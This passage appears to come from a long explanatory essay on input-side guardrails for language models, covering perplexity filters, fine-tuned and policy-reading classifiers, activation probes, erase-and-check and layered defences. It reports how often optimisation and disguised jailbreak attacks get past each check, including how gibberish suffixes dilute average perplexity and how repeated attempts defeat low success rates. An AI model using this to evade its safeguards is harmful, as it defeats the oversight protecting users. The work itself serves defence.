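Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that a language model gave each token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If the probability was 1/5,000 for every token, the perplexity is 5,000.

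Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that blocks a prompt when the logarithm of its perplexity exceeds a threshold. Because this score is an average over all tokens, a short piece of gibberish can have little effect on the score of a long prompt. If 90 ordinary tokens average 3 and 10 gibberish tokens average 9, the whole prompt scores only 3.6. Jain and colleagues also tested a windowed version, which splits the prompt into pieces of ten tokens and blocks it if any piece exceeds the threshold. In this example, a piece containing only the gibberish would score 9.

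They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed. The filter detects only the odd text that an optimisation attack adds. It worked almost perfectly on all five models they tested against attacks that didn't account for it. Attacks that did account for it got past the windowed version about 20% of the time at the strongest setting at which the attack still worked at all.

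Averaged over the five models, the basic filter wrongly flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed version about 9%, though the windowed version's rate ranged from roughly 2% to 16% depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered this far too many to block outright, and suggested that a service apply other defences to flagged prompts or use the flags to help find malicious users. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* gives the naturally high perplexity of code, web addresses and mathematics as one cause of such errors. The check can add almost no computation, though, because the model already computes the necessary probabilities.

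Newer optimisation attacks produce fluent text, which weakens this approach considerably. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for the point in the prompt where the added text begins. At each token they measure the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model finds many next tokens plausible. They use the system prompt to establish what is normal, convert each later value into a number of standard deviations above or below that, *z*ₜ, and keep a running total:

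*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

The constant *k* allows for ordinary variation, and the test raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A long run of slightly unusual tokens raises the total more than one surprising word does. In the designers' own tests on Llama-2-7B, with *k* set to zero, the AUROC was 0.88. Of the alarms, 79.6% fell inside the added text, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity.

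Neither kind of statistical test would help much in detecting a disguised request that a person wrote in ordinary prose, because nothing about its wording is improbable.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

Developers can instead train a model on labelled inputs to label new ones. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, covered later, work this way. Meta's Llama Guard, introduced in *Llama Guard* (2023), is probably the best-known family of open classifiers.

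Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained further to judge conversations. Its prompt contains a list of hazard categories, such as violent crimes, followed by the conversation to check. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds the codes of the categories that apply. An operator can simply use the answer, or can use the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as a score. Suppose that before converting its outputs into probabilities the model assigns 2.0 to "unsafe" and 0.5 to "safe". Considering only those two words, the score is:

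e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.82

Later versions range from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, and the largest, Llama Guard 4, accepts images as well as text. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, compare several of them by F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged inputs that are really unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe inputs that the classifier flags:

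F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On AEGIS 2.0, a public collection of labelled prompts, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 2 and 3 scored 76.8 and 77.3 out of 100, while the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored only 49.6. Newer versions do not always score higher. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that contain alarming words, Llama Guard 4 scored 83.3 and Llama Guard 3 scored 87.0.

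Meta's much smaller Prompt Guard classifiers detect attack techniques rather than harmful subjects. The larger second-generation model, with 86 million parameters, scored only 8.5 on AEGIS 2.0, but it isn't designed to flag a plain request for ransomware, which contains no attack technique. An operator that relied on Prompt Guard alone might stop many disguised requests but let plain ones through.

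Islam and colleagues built their own classifier, ARBITER, for inputs that have both an innocent and a harmful reading. It first writes the best case that the input is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, using up to 24 tokens for each. It compares the two cases in up to 40 more tokens, then gives its label and quotes any phrases that led to an unsafe label. For the administrator's question, the safe case could mention the need to recover files, and the unsafe case could mention the interest in how the malware works.

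ARBITER began as Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, and was trained on arguments that the same model had generated. Ordinary training averages the error over every token, so a one-word verdict counts for little beside dozens of tokens of argument. Islam and colleagues instead averaged the error separately for each part of the output, so that a wrong verdict counted more.

All of ARBITER's results come from its designers' tests. A version trained on AEGIS 2.0 scored 84.23 on a different collection, WildGuardMix, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 76.8. The new training method seems to have contributed more than the two-sided argument did. With ordinary training on AEGIS 2.0, ARBITER scored 77.83 on that collection's test prompts, worse than the 83.94 of a version that wrote no argument. With the new method it scored 87.09, only slightly more than the 86.77 of a version that wrote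 one-sided reasoning. The two-sided argument helped more in some tests on unfamiliar collections.

ARBITER's false positive rate also varied widely between collections. The version trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts in XSTest, 6.18% in WildGuardMix and 38.45% in AEGIS 2.0. The collections may be labelled under different definitions of "unsafe", in which case some of these errors are differences of policy. An operator would still have to test such a guardrail on its own traffic and policy before trusting any published rate.

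Writing an argument makes ARBITER slower. It takes 0.664 seconds per input, compared with 0.067 for a similar classifier that does not write one. The argument also does not always explain the verdict. Two people reviewed 200 examples and found that the comparison of the two cases agreed with the final label only about 85% of the time.

### General models that apply a written policy

Fine-tuning builds one policy into the classifier, so a provider that changes its mind about penetration testing may need to relabel examples and train again. A policy-reading model avoids this because the operator sends it a written policy along with the input and asks whether the input breaks that policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released with open weights in 2025, works this way and reasons about the policy before giving a label. A company that allows penetration testing and a company that forbids it can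 use the same model with different policies.

This flexibility makes screening slower, because the model has to process the policy with every input and write out its reasoning. The policy also has to be precise. "Do not help with hacking" does not determine whether the administrator's question is allowed, but a policy that lists incident response as permitted and writing malware as prohibited does. The input may contain instructions aimed at the guardrail, so operators have to test policy-reading models for prompt injection too.

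Zhang and colleagues' SelfGrader also has a general model apply a written standard, but it produces a score without any written reasoning. By default, the protected model grades the input itself, in a separate run before it answers, using a scale from 0 to 100 for how malicious the input is. The score is the average of all 101 possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 80 a probability of 0.6 and 30 a probability of 0.4, the score is 60, whereas sampling a single grade would give 80 on some runs and 30 on others.

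SelfGrader then asks in the same way how benign the input is, and combines the two scores:

*s* = ½ × *s*(malicious) + ½ × (100 − *s*(benign))

The guardrail blocks any input with a combined score above 50. The administrator's question might get 60 for maliciousness, because it concerns ransomware, and 90 for benignness, because it is about recovery. The combined score is ½ × 60 + ½ × (100 − 90) = 35, so the question passes, although the guardrail would have blocked it on the maliciousness score alone.

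In the designers' own tests, SelfGrader let 2.51% of attack prompts through and wrongly blocked 1.91% of harmless ones. Without the second question, it wrongly blocked 29.26% of harmless prompts. Removing the graded sample inputs from its instructions had an even larger effect, letting 70.27% of the attacks through. A general model given a written policy may therefore perform much worse without worked examples, at least when it has to give a grade without reasoning first.

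SelfGrader did worst on attacks translated into other languages, letting 11.75% through. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far its score can be from an ideal one. But the limit includes terms for the model's own errors of judgement, so it does not guarantee that any particular attack will score above 50.

### Detectors that read the protected model's activations

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Hong and colleagues classify detectors that use these numbers separately from those that read only the text. Harmful and harmless prompts often produce different activations, and a simple detector, called a probe, learns to tell them apart:

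score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of activations at some point in the model, and developers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples. The term *w* · *h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, which takes far less computation than running a second language model.

A probe is only partly an input-side guardrail, because the protected model has to process the whole input before there are any activations to read. The probe can then stop the service before the model produces the first token of an answer, but the operator has already used the compute to process the input, which a separate classifier would have avoided. The operator also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through someone else's service usually can't add a probe. When the developer replaces the model, it has to retrain the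 probe.

Some detectors in this group use gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model would alter its output. Computing gradients typically takes more time and memory than processing the prompt. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the gradient-based detector GradSafe took 3.23 seconds per input and used more than 50 gigabytes of extra memory, while SelfGrader took 0.77 seconds and used well under one gigabyte.

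### Why operators chain checks

Zhang and colleagues tested many other guardrails against six sets of attacks on Llama 3 8B. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six sets.

| Guardrail | How it scores an input | Attack prompts let through (%) | Time per input (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Statistical test | 93.67 | 0.20 |
| Llama Guard, on inputs | Fine-tuned classifier | 70.05 | 0.71 |
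| Prompt Guard | Small fine-tuned classifier | 40.67 | 10.28 |
| GuardReasoner, on inputs | Fine-tuned classifier that reasons first | 24.13 | 11.90 |
| Gradient Cuff | Gradient-based detector | 7.67 | 39.76 |
| SelfGrader | General model with a written standard | 2.51 | 0.77 |

SelfGrader's designers ran this comparison. They cite the 2023 Llama Guard paper, so the table doesn't show how newer versions would do. Prompt Guard took more than ten times as long as the far larger Llama Guard, which is odd and suggests that the times depend partly on how the researchers ran each system. A low share of missed attacks can also be misleading. QGuard, a guardrail the table leaves out, let no attacks through but also blocked nearly every harmless prompt.

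Differences in cost this large are the main reason to combine checks. If a first check costs 1 unit and sends 5% of traffic to a second check that costs 50 units, the average cost per input is:

1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units

A service can chain two checks, running the second only on inputs that the first flags. This takes less computation than running the second check on every input. It can also reduce false positives if the service blocks only inputs that both checks flag. If the first check flags 5% of legitimate inputs and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the service blocks 0.1% of legitimate inputs. However, the second check never receives attacks that the first one misses. If the first check flags 90% of attacks and the second confirms 95% of those, the chain catches only 85.5%. Operators therefore set a low threshold for the first check, accepting many false alarms because the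 second check can correct them.

Real savings can be much smaller than in this example. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their entropy test to decide which inputs to send to Llama Guard, in a simulation where most traffic was harmless. They report 17% to 22% fewer calls to Llama Guard with no loss of detection quality. With the example's figures, a 20% reduction in calls would lower the average only to 41 units.

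GuardrailAgent (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) runs up to two checks in sequence. The first compares an input with a store of known jailbreak prompts and blocks close matches. Everything else goes to the second, in which a language model compares the input with summaries of attack strategies taken from research papers. Either check can block an input by itself. This catches more attacks than requiring both to agree, but it saves little money because a harmless input normally matches nothing in the store and so goes through both checks.

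When its output-side guardrail catches an attack that the input check missed, GuardrailAgent also adds that attack to the store. Starting with an empty store, it went from detecting 3.3% of attacks to detecting 80% after about 90 attack prompts. This worked well on attacks that reuse a fixed template, but less well when another language model rewrites every prompt, because the new prompts don't closely resemble the old ones.

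In the designers' tests, GuardrailAgent's input check detected 93.1% of attacks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model they chose partly for its weak built-in protection, while Llama Guard 4 detected 67.6%. But GuardrailAgent also wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Chang and colleagues ran every competing guardrail at its default settings, so their test doesn't show how many attacks Llama Guard 4 would catch if an operator lowered its threshold until it also flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts.

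GuardrailAgent's input check took 6.8 seconds and cost about $0.006 per input, mostly because it calls a commercial language model several times. A service with a million inputs a day would pay about $6,000 a day, and every user would have a noticeable wait. A company could more easily justify using it as a second stage, for the few inputs that a cheaper check had already flagged.

### Erase-and-check: an input check with a proof

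All the detection rates above come from testing guardrails on particular attacks, and a new attack may do better. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed a check with a mathematical guarantee, which is rare among input-side guardrails. Their method, erase-and-check, works with any filter that labels text as harmful or safe. In its simplest form it has three steps:

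1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two tokens, and so on up to a limit of *d* tokens.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a harmful request, and *d* is 20. When erase-and-check has removed 15 tokens, what remains is exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request, erase-and-check must block the longer prompt, whatever the 15 tokens were. Some filters give different answers on different runs, so Kumar and colleagues state the guarantee in terms of probability. For a harmful request *P* and any addition *A* of at most *d* tokens:

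Pr(erase-and-check blocks *P* + *A*) ≥ Pr(the filter flags *P*)

A tester can therefore find the guaranteed detection rate just by running the filter on unaltered harmful requests. The rate was 92% with Llama 2 prompted to classify text as harmful or not harmful. It was 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier that the researchers fine-tuned for the purpose, though on only 120 test requests. When the researchers ran an optimisation attack against the DistilBERT filter without the erasing step, its detection rate fell to zero.

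The method can also cover tokens added elsewhere in the prompt, but it has to check many more versions. For one block of tokens inserted anywhere, the number of versions grows with the length of the prompt multiplied by *d*. For scattered tokens, it has to try every combination. A 20-token prompt has 60,460 versions with up to six tokens removed, and a 100-token prompt has about 1.27 billion. On the short prompts in the study, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover a single block of up to 30 tokens, and 28 seconds to cover six scattered tokens. Legitimate users wait longest, because the method can stop as soon as it finds a harmful version but has to check every version of a safe prompt.

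Each extra version also adds a chance of a false positive. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe texts, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would wrongly block about 10% of safe prompts. In practice the errors overlap because the versions are similar. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 filter still passed 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT filter 98%. But erasing words can turn an innocent question into a harmful one. For example, removing the end of "How do I write ransomware detection rules?" leaves "How do I write ransomware". Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by including shortened versions of safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data.

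An operator can give up the guarantee to save time. One variant checks only a random 30% of the shortened versions. With DistilBERT, it still detected more than 90% of attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt.

The guarantee covers only added tokens, up to the limit. It doesn't apply if the attacker translates the request, replaces its words or wraps it in a story longer than *d* tokens, because erasing a few tokens never recovers the original. The disguised request for ransomware shares no wording with the plain one, so it is outside the guarantee. Whether erase-and-check blocks it depends on how well the filter detects the disguise.

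## The argument for screening inputs, premise by premise

Every guardrail described so far misses some attacks and blocks some legitimate requests, so a provider needs a reason to run one at all. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Trained refusals fail under manipulation often enough to matter.
2. A separate check fails on partly different inputs.
3. The check's errors on legitimate traffic are affordable.
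4. Stopping a request before the model answers gains something that later checks do not.

If all four premises are true, a provider should screen inputs before the model sees them. None of the premises is true of every service, and each is open to a serious objection.

### Do trained refusals fail often enough?

The 39 open models in the MLCommons benchmark gave unsafe answers to about 20% of plain prompts and 40% of altered ones. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack on two older open models and found a wider gap in one of them. Vicuna-7B, which has fairly weak safety training, gave harmful answers to 7% of 100 plain requests and to 74% once the attack had rewritten them. Llama-2-7B, which has stronger safety training, gave harmful answers to about 15% of the rewritten requests.

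Whether 15% is often enough to matter depends on what the answers contain. A bank can tolerate an assistant that sometimes writes limericks. But a 15% rate is a serious problem if the answer could be working ransomware and an attacker who gets a refusal can try again.

The difference between the two models also supports the objection that developers should improve the main model instead. A model that refuses reliably needs no separate check, and it keeps refusing when its weights are run elsewhere, whereas a guardrail stays on the provider's servers. The main model is usually larger than the classifier in front of it, so it has a better chance of understanding a disguised request. A provider with a good classifier may also put off fixing the main model's weakness. Developers could go further and filter dangerous material out of the training data, which would leave less for a jailbreak to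 extract.

Developers should try to make the model itself safe, but so far this hasn't worked well enough to replace other safeguards. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Rapid Response* that people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of their release. They feared a repeat of research on image classifiers, where a decade of work and thousands of papers on resisting attacks had led to what Nicholas Carlini called "limited progress". Filtering the training data also has drawbacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the same biological data can help a model assist with vaccines and help someone modify a pathogen. A model can also work out a dangerous method from harmless pieces, or get the missing knowledge from the prompt.

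Better training reduces the number of harmful answers an input check can prevent. If a model answers 15 of 100 attacks, a check that catches every attack can prevent 15 harmful answers. If training lowers that number to one, the check can prevent only one, but it still blocks as many legitimate requests as before.

### Does the check fail on different inputs?

The case for several layers, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), is that no single technique guarantees enough safety. The paper uses the common picture of protections as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. A second slice helps only where it covers a hole in the first. For a model and a check in front of it, the share of attacks that get past both is:

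P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(check fails, given that the model fails)

Suppose 20% of attacks get past the model's training and 5% get past the check. If the two fail independently, 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of attacks get past both. But the attacks that get past the training may be the best disguised, which would make them harder for the check to catch too. If 15% of them also get past the check, 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of attacks get past both, three times as many.

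In that case the check misses at least 10% of the attacks, so the 5% figure must have come from a test on different attacks. An operator could easily make this mistake by testing the check on old, published attacks and then facing new ones. If the check misses 5% of the attacks the service actually receives, at most 5% can get past both layers.

For two layers tested on the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula that includes the overlap:

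P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With rates of 20% and 5%, both fail 1% of the time if the correlation is zero, 2.7% if it is a modest 0.2, and 5% if it is about 0.46, the highest possible value. Operators rarely know the correlation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of generative systems that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

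An input check helps less when the same attacks tend to get past both it and the model, but it can still help. If 20% of attacks would succeed against the model alone and 10% get past both, the check has halved the number that succeed.

A pretext that works on the main model can often fail on the classifier, which is a reason to expect their failures to be partly independent. But the classifier is often a language model too, and may have learned from much the same text, so some overlap is also to be expected.

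Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on agents' proposed actions miss the same ones. Of 560 actions that should have been stopped, a layer of fixed text patterns missed 13.4% and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if the misses were independent. With two language-model judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

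Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate of the layers)

The average is a geometric mean. By this formula, the patterns and the judge together count as about 2.1 layers, while the two judges together count as only about 1.3.

How well a check does alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. Yang added patterns for cloud services, which cut the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human reviewer as misses). But the new patterns caught none of the actions that any set of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the actions by itself, yet it caught a few that sets of three judges had missed.

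A language-model guardrail in front of a language model is more like the two judges than the patterns and the judge, so an operator shouldn't expect the full benefit of multiplying their miss rates. The comparison is loose, because Yang tested actions instead of prompts and nobody adapted those actions to evade the checks. Some actions may also be hard for any judge to recognise as harmful. Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on the method.

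A check that works by a different mechanism may still add nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, one at a time, and adapted the attack to each. A guard model that read both prompts and answers cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. One of those five, a simple statistical test of the text that used no language model, hardly ever blocked anything. The guard model did less well against a different attack, letting 19% through.

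When the safeguards other than the guard model failed together, it was often mainly because the request sought a harmful answer that was easy to get from Vicuna whichever of these safeguards it had. The average correlation between these safeguards' failures was 0.585, but it fell to 0.171 once the researchers controlled for how readily the unprotected model gave each answer.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

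An attacker can try again even when the check and the model fail independently. The table shows the results of the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, for several success rates.

| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts needed | Chance of a success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the model alone) | 5 | Almost 100% |
| 10% (model and check, large overlap) | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 1% (model and check, independent) | 100 | 63% |
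| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |

A 1% success rate won't keep out someone willing to make 100 attempts, but the attacker needs twenty times as many attempts as against the model alone, which makes the attack slower and easier to notice. Anthropic says its classifiers make successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 very costly and laborious to produce. This protection disappears once somebody finds a reliable technique and posts it, because the next attacker may need only one attempt.

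### False confidence

An operator who sees a check blocking attacks may conclude that the service is safe and take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose the check halves the attack success rate, but the operator then connects the model to customer records, which triples the damage from each successful attack. The expected damage rises by half, even though the check works as promised.

Some of the evidence supports this worry. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined their results for six safeguards tested separately, leaving out the guard model, and predicted that 47% of attacks would get past all six. When they attacked the assembled system, 57% did. Their predictions were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. An operator may also be running a different check from the one it tested. In Yang's study, a supplier ran the wrong version of one judge for 50 of 112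 batches of actions, and for 36 of those 50 the only sign of the error was the model name in the records.

A guardrail that scores well can give its operator false confidence. The best remedy is to test the complete service with attacks before relying on it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test safeguards both separately and together. The risk of false confidence is a good reason not to give a model more access just because its guardrail scored well, but it justifies going without the guardrail only if the operator can't resist granting that access.

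### Can legitimate users afford the errors?

In the earlier example, about 1% of requests were malicious, and the check already blocked more harmless requests than malicious ones. Malicious requests are probably rarer than that on most services. A hypothetical service might receive one million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and use a check that detects 95% of the malicious ones.

| False positive rate | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
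|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | About 500 | 16% |

The last column comes from the formula

share correct = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the share of requests that are malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.01%.

Counting all 95 blocks also overstates the benefit, since the model would have refused some of those requests anyway. If the model would have answered only 20 of the 100, and the check catches 95% of those, the check prevents 19 successful attacks. The service then blocks about 260 legitimate requests for each attack it prevents at a false positive rate of 0.5%, or about 26 at a rate of 0.05%.

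Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what happens after a block. A user who gets an answer from a less capable model, as with Fable 5, may lose little. If the service instead closed accounts after a single flag, and each request came from a different person, then at the 0.5% rate it would close the accounts of more than 50 innocent people for every attacker.

The errors also fall unevenly. If all 5,000 wrong blocks fell on security staff who sent 50,000 of the million requests, those staff would lose one request in ten and everyone else would lose none. Alotaibi and Ahmed saw a similar concentration when they set a probe to block 1% of general instructions. With the probe, the service refused 26% of harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, up from 8% without it.

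Adding layers increases refusals of harmless prompts. All seven safeguards together refused 83 of the 100 harmless counterparts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. They also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from another test of over-refusal. Few providers would accept so many refusals to lower the attack success rate from 3% with the guard model alone to about 2%, a difference too small for the experiment to confirm.

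Anthropic defends its false positives by saying that it accepted a wide safety margin on Fable 5 so that it could make the model's other capabilities widely available. If the only alternative to a strict check was no general release, most users were better off with the check, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that was the choice.

### When the text does not reveal the intent

A penetration tester and a criminal can send the same request. Suppose 1,000 identical requests arrive for help exploiting a software flaw, 990 from testers and 10 from criminals. A classifier that uses only the text must treat them all alike, either blocking the 990 testers or letting the 10 criminals through, however much it is improved. The problem is worst in biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can often be used to protect or to harm, and where providers most want to screen inputs.

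This is true of identical requests, but it applies equally to the model's own refusals and to checks on its answers. With any of these safeguards, the provider must decide whether the damage the 10 could do outweighs the burden on the 990. The provider can also use information from outside the request. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving verified medical researchers a version of the model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. It also recommends research into checks that adjust their sensitivity to the context and the user's history.

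Often, though, harmful and harmless requests on the same subject do differ in their wording. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guardrail made by the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies. They taught it about gambling using both requests for help with gambling and harmless requests on the topic, such as requests for material that discourages it. In their tests, the share of harmful requests that the guardrail caught rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, while its false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. The wording of the hospital administrator's question about recovering files probably also distinguishes it from a request for ransomware, because the administrator is asking for something different.

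### Privacy and legitimate research

The service in the example has to screen a million requests, including questions about people's illnesses, debts and marriages, to find 100 malicious ones. Very few of the users have done anything to justify suspicion. But the main model has to process their messages anyway, so scoring them automatically and discarding the score straight away adds little intrusion.

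The intrusion is greater if the service stores messages or lets staff read them, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges privacy concerns about both. In the example, staff who reviewed every flag would read about 5,000 innocent messages to find 95 malicious ones. At the lower false positive rate, they would read about 500 innocent messages. A more accurate check also protects privacy, as long as the provider doesn't respond by keeping more data.

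Screening burdens researchers more than most users because their questions look most like misuse. Verified access helps people whose employers can vouch for them, but a student or an independent researcher may not qualify. The provider could reduce this burden by offering a quick appeal and telling users clearly what it blocked, though that information would also help attackers.

### Is it better to check the answer?

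Even an accurate and practical check doesn't have to happen before the model sees the request. An output-side guardrail can examine the model's response, which an input-side guardrail has to predict. An attacker can word a request for ransomware in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain the ransomware, so an output-side guardrail has a more stable target. It can also let the administrator's alarming question reach the model and then approve the harmless advice that follows.

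If the service can hold back an answer until a check finishes, checking the output is probably the better choice for ordinary text. But many chatbots show the answer as the model writes it. Peng and colleagues chose input checks partly because they allow such streaming and add little delay. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a trained classifier can examine an answer during generation and intervene immediately, but by then the user may have seen part of it. That part could include a whole password, which may be only a few words long, though the first few words of a long program would be of little use to an attacker.

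The timing of a check matters more for agents. Yang points out that an agent can delete a company's live database or publish a password in a single tool call. A check on the final answer would come too late. An input check can prevent the damage by stopping the request before the agent starts. A check on each proposed action can also prevent it, with the advantage of being based on what the agent is about to do. The input check is most useful when the request itself shows that the task is harmful.

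Saving computation is a weaker reason for checking inputs. The main model does not process blocked requests, but the check has to run on every request. With a 0.5% false positive rate, the service in the example blocks about 0.5% of its traffic, so the check saves computation only if it uses less than about 0.5% of the computation needed for an average answer. A very small classifier might manage that, but a guardrail that writes out its reasoning probably would not. About 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate, so most of the saving comes from refusing legitimate requests. The check saves more computation if someone floods the service with automated attacks.

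A company that can't retrain its model can still restrict it with a guardrail, a separate check that leaves the model unchanged. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes work with Transurban, a toll-road operator that had replaced a menu-based customer assistant in Australia with one built on a language model. Transurban had written every reply the old assistant could give, but it couldn't do the same for the new one. The benefit of a guardrail here comes from keeping the check separate from the model, so an output check would provide it too.

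### How quickly a check can learn

Operators can also update any separate check without retraining the main model, which they need to do because attacks change. Yang and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plain unsafe prompts. When they rewrote the prompts using three types of attack absent from its training data, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

*Rapid Response* provided early evidence that an input check can adapt to new attacks from very few examples. Peng and colleagues took six known attack strategies and assumed the provider had seen only a few successful examples of each. In a step they call jailbreak proliferation, a language model then wrote 1,000 variations per strategy, imitating the style of an example but asking for different harmful content.

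The researchers used the variations and harmless prompts to adapt five defences. One had a language model write text patterns to block, and another gave Llama Guard 2 further training. They tested the defences on GPT-4o and two smaller open models, using new attacks that followed either the same strategies or altered versions of them.

Further training of Llama Guard 2 worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategies and more than 15 for the altered versions. The written patterns also cut the rate by a factor of more than 15 for the same strategies, but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones. Without proliferation, when the researchers trained Llama Guard 2 only on the observed examples, the average success rate over both kinds of test was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when they added the 1,000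 variations.

The further-trained guardrail refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. This result may make it look a little better than it is, since the harmless prompts in its training came from the same collection as those in the test.

Updating defences quickly doesn't help the people harmed by the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak after the user has received the answer, and they warn that rapid response may be inadequate if one answer can directly cause substantial harm. Rapid response suits attacks that take a long series of exchanges, or that people try out on trivial requests first. The study didn't test attackers who knew how the defence adapts.

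Later systems have tried to find new attacks automatically. AdaptiveGuard looks for inputs unlike its training data and trains itself on them. In its designers' tests, it reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard, though one attack took 38. This method fails when a harmful request looks ordinary. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on what they call misinformation about territorial sovereignty, it flagged none of the inputs as unusual, so it never adapted.

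Sangfor's system for updating its guardrail has been in use since April 2026. It groups requests whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and staff decide whether a group is a real threat. The system then writes new examples, retrains the guardrail and tests it. Sangfor reports that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by the old manual process. It also reports that in two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats by itself. The system failed on an attack in a language for which the models writing the examples had little training data, and it doesn't yet handle longer conversations.

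Ming and colleagues kept the human decision at the start because it makes the system harder to poison with false examples. GuardrailAgent can search for new research and attack collections every week or month and update itself with nobody checking. This takes less human work, but someone could publish misleading data for it to find.

Anthropic retrained its classifier for Fable 5 in no more than 18 days, the time between the export controls and their removal. The company now promises to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is creating a team to watch reporting channels around the clock.

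Fast updating conflicts with privacy, because the provider has to monitor real conversations to find what its check misses. Fast updating also works for any policy, good or bad. Sangfor's guardrail learned to block claims about territorial sovereignty as efficiently as it learned to block gambling content, and a claim about sovereignty that one government calls misinformation may be someone's honest opinion.

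### What the argument establishes

The four premises justify an input guardrail as one layer of protection on services where it stops attacks the model would have answered and where users blocked by mistake lose little. The case is strongest for chatbots that show answers as they write them and for agents that can do damage with one action. It is weaker where the service can check every answer before releasing it.

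The argument doesn't show that the guardrail is a sufficient defence. An attacker who makes enough attempts can still get past it, and it can miss a request whose text doesn't reveal the danger. Anthropic likewise says that none of Fable 5's safeguards is a perfect defence by itself. A provider that adds an input check still has to plan for attacks that reach the model, and should give the model only as much access as the provider is prepared to see misused.

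## What tests of guarded systems show

Few published tests directly measure how many attacks an input check stops that the rest of the service would miss. Most measure how often attacks get past a complete system, with its trained refusals, input check and output check all running. Anthropic's first study of its Constitutional Classifiers mostly does the same, but includes one comparison with only the input check switched on.

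### Classifiers trained from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a list of rules in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. The rules describe both restricted content, such as how to acquire controlled chemicals, and permitted content, such as school chemistry or the properties of household products.

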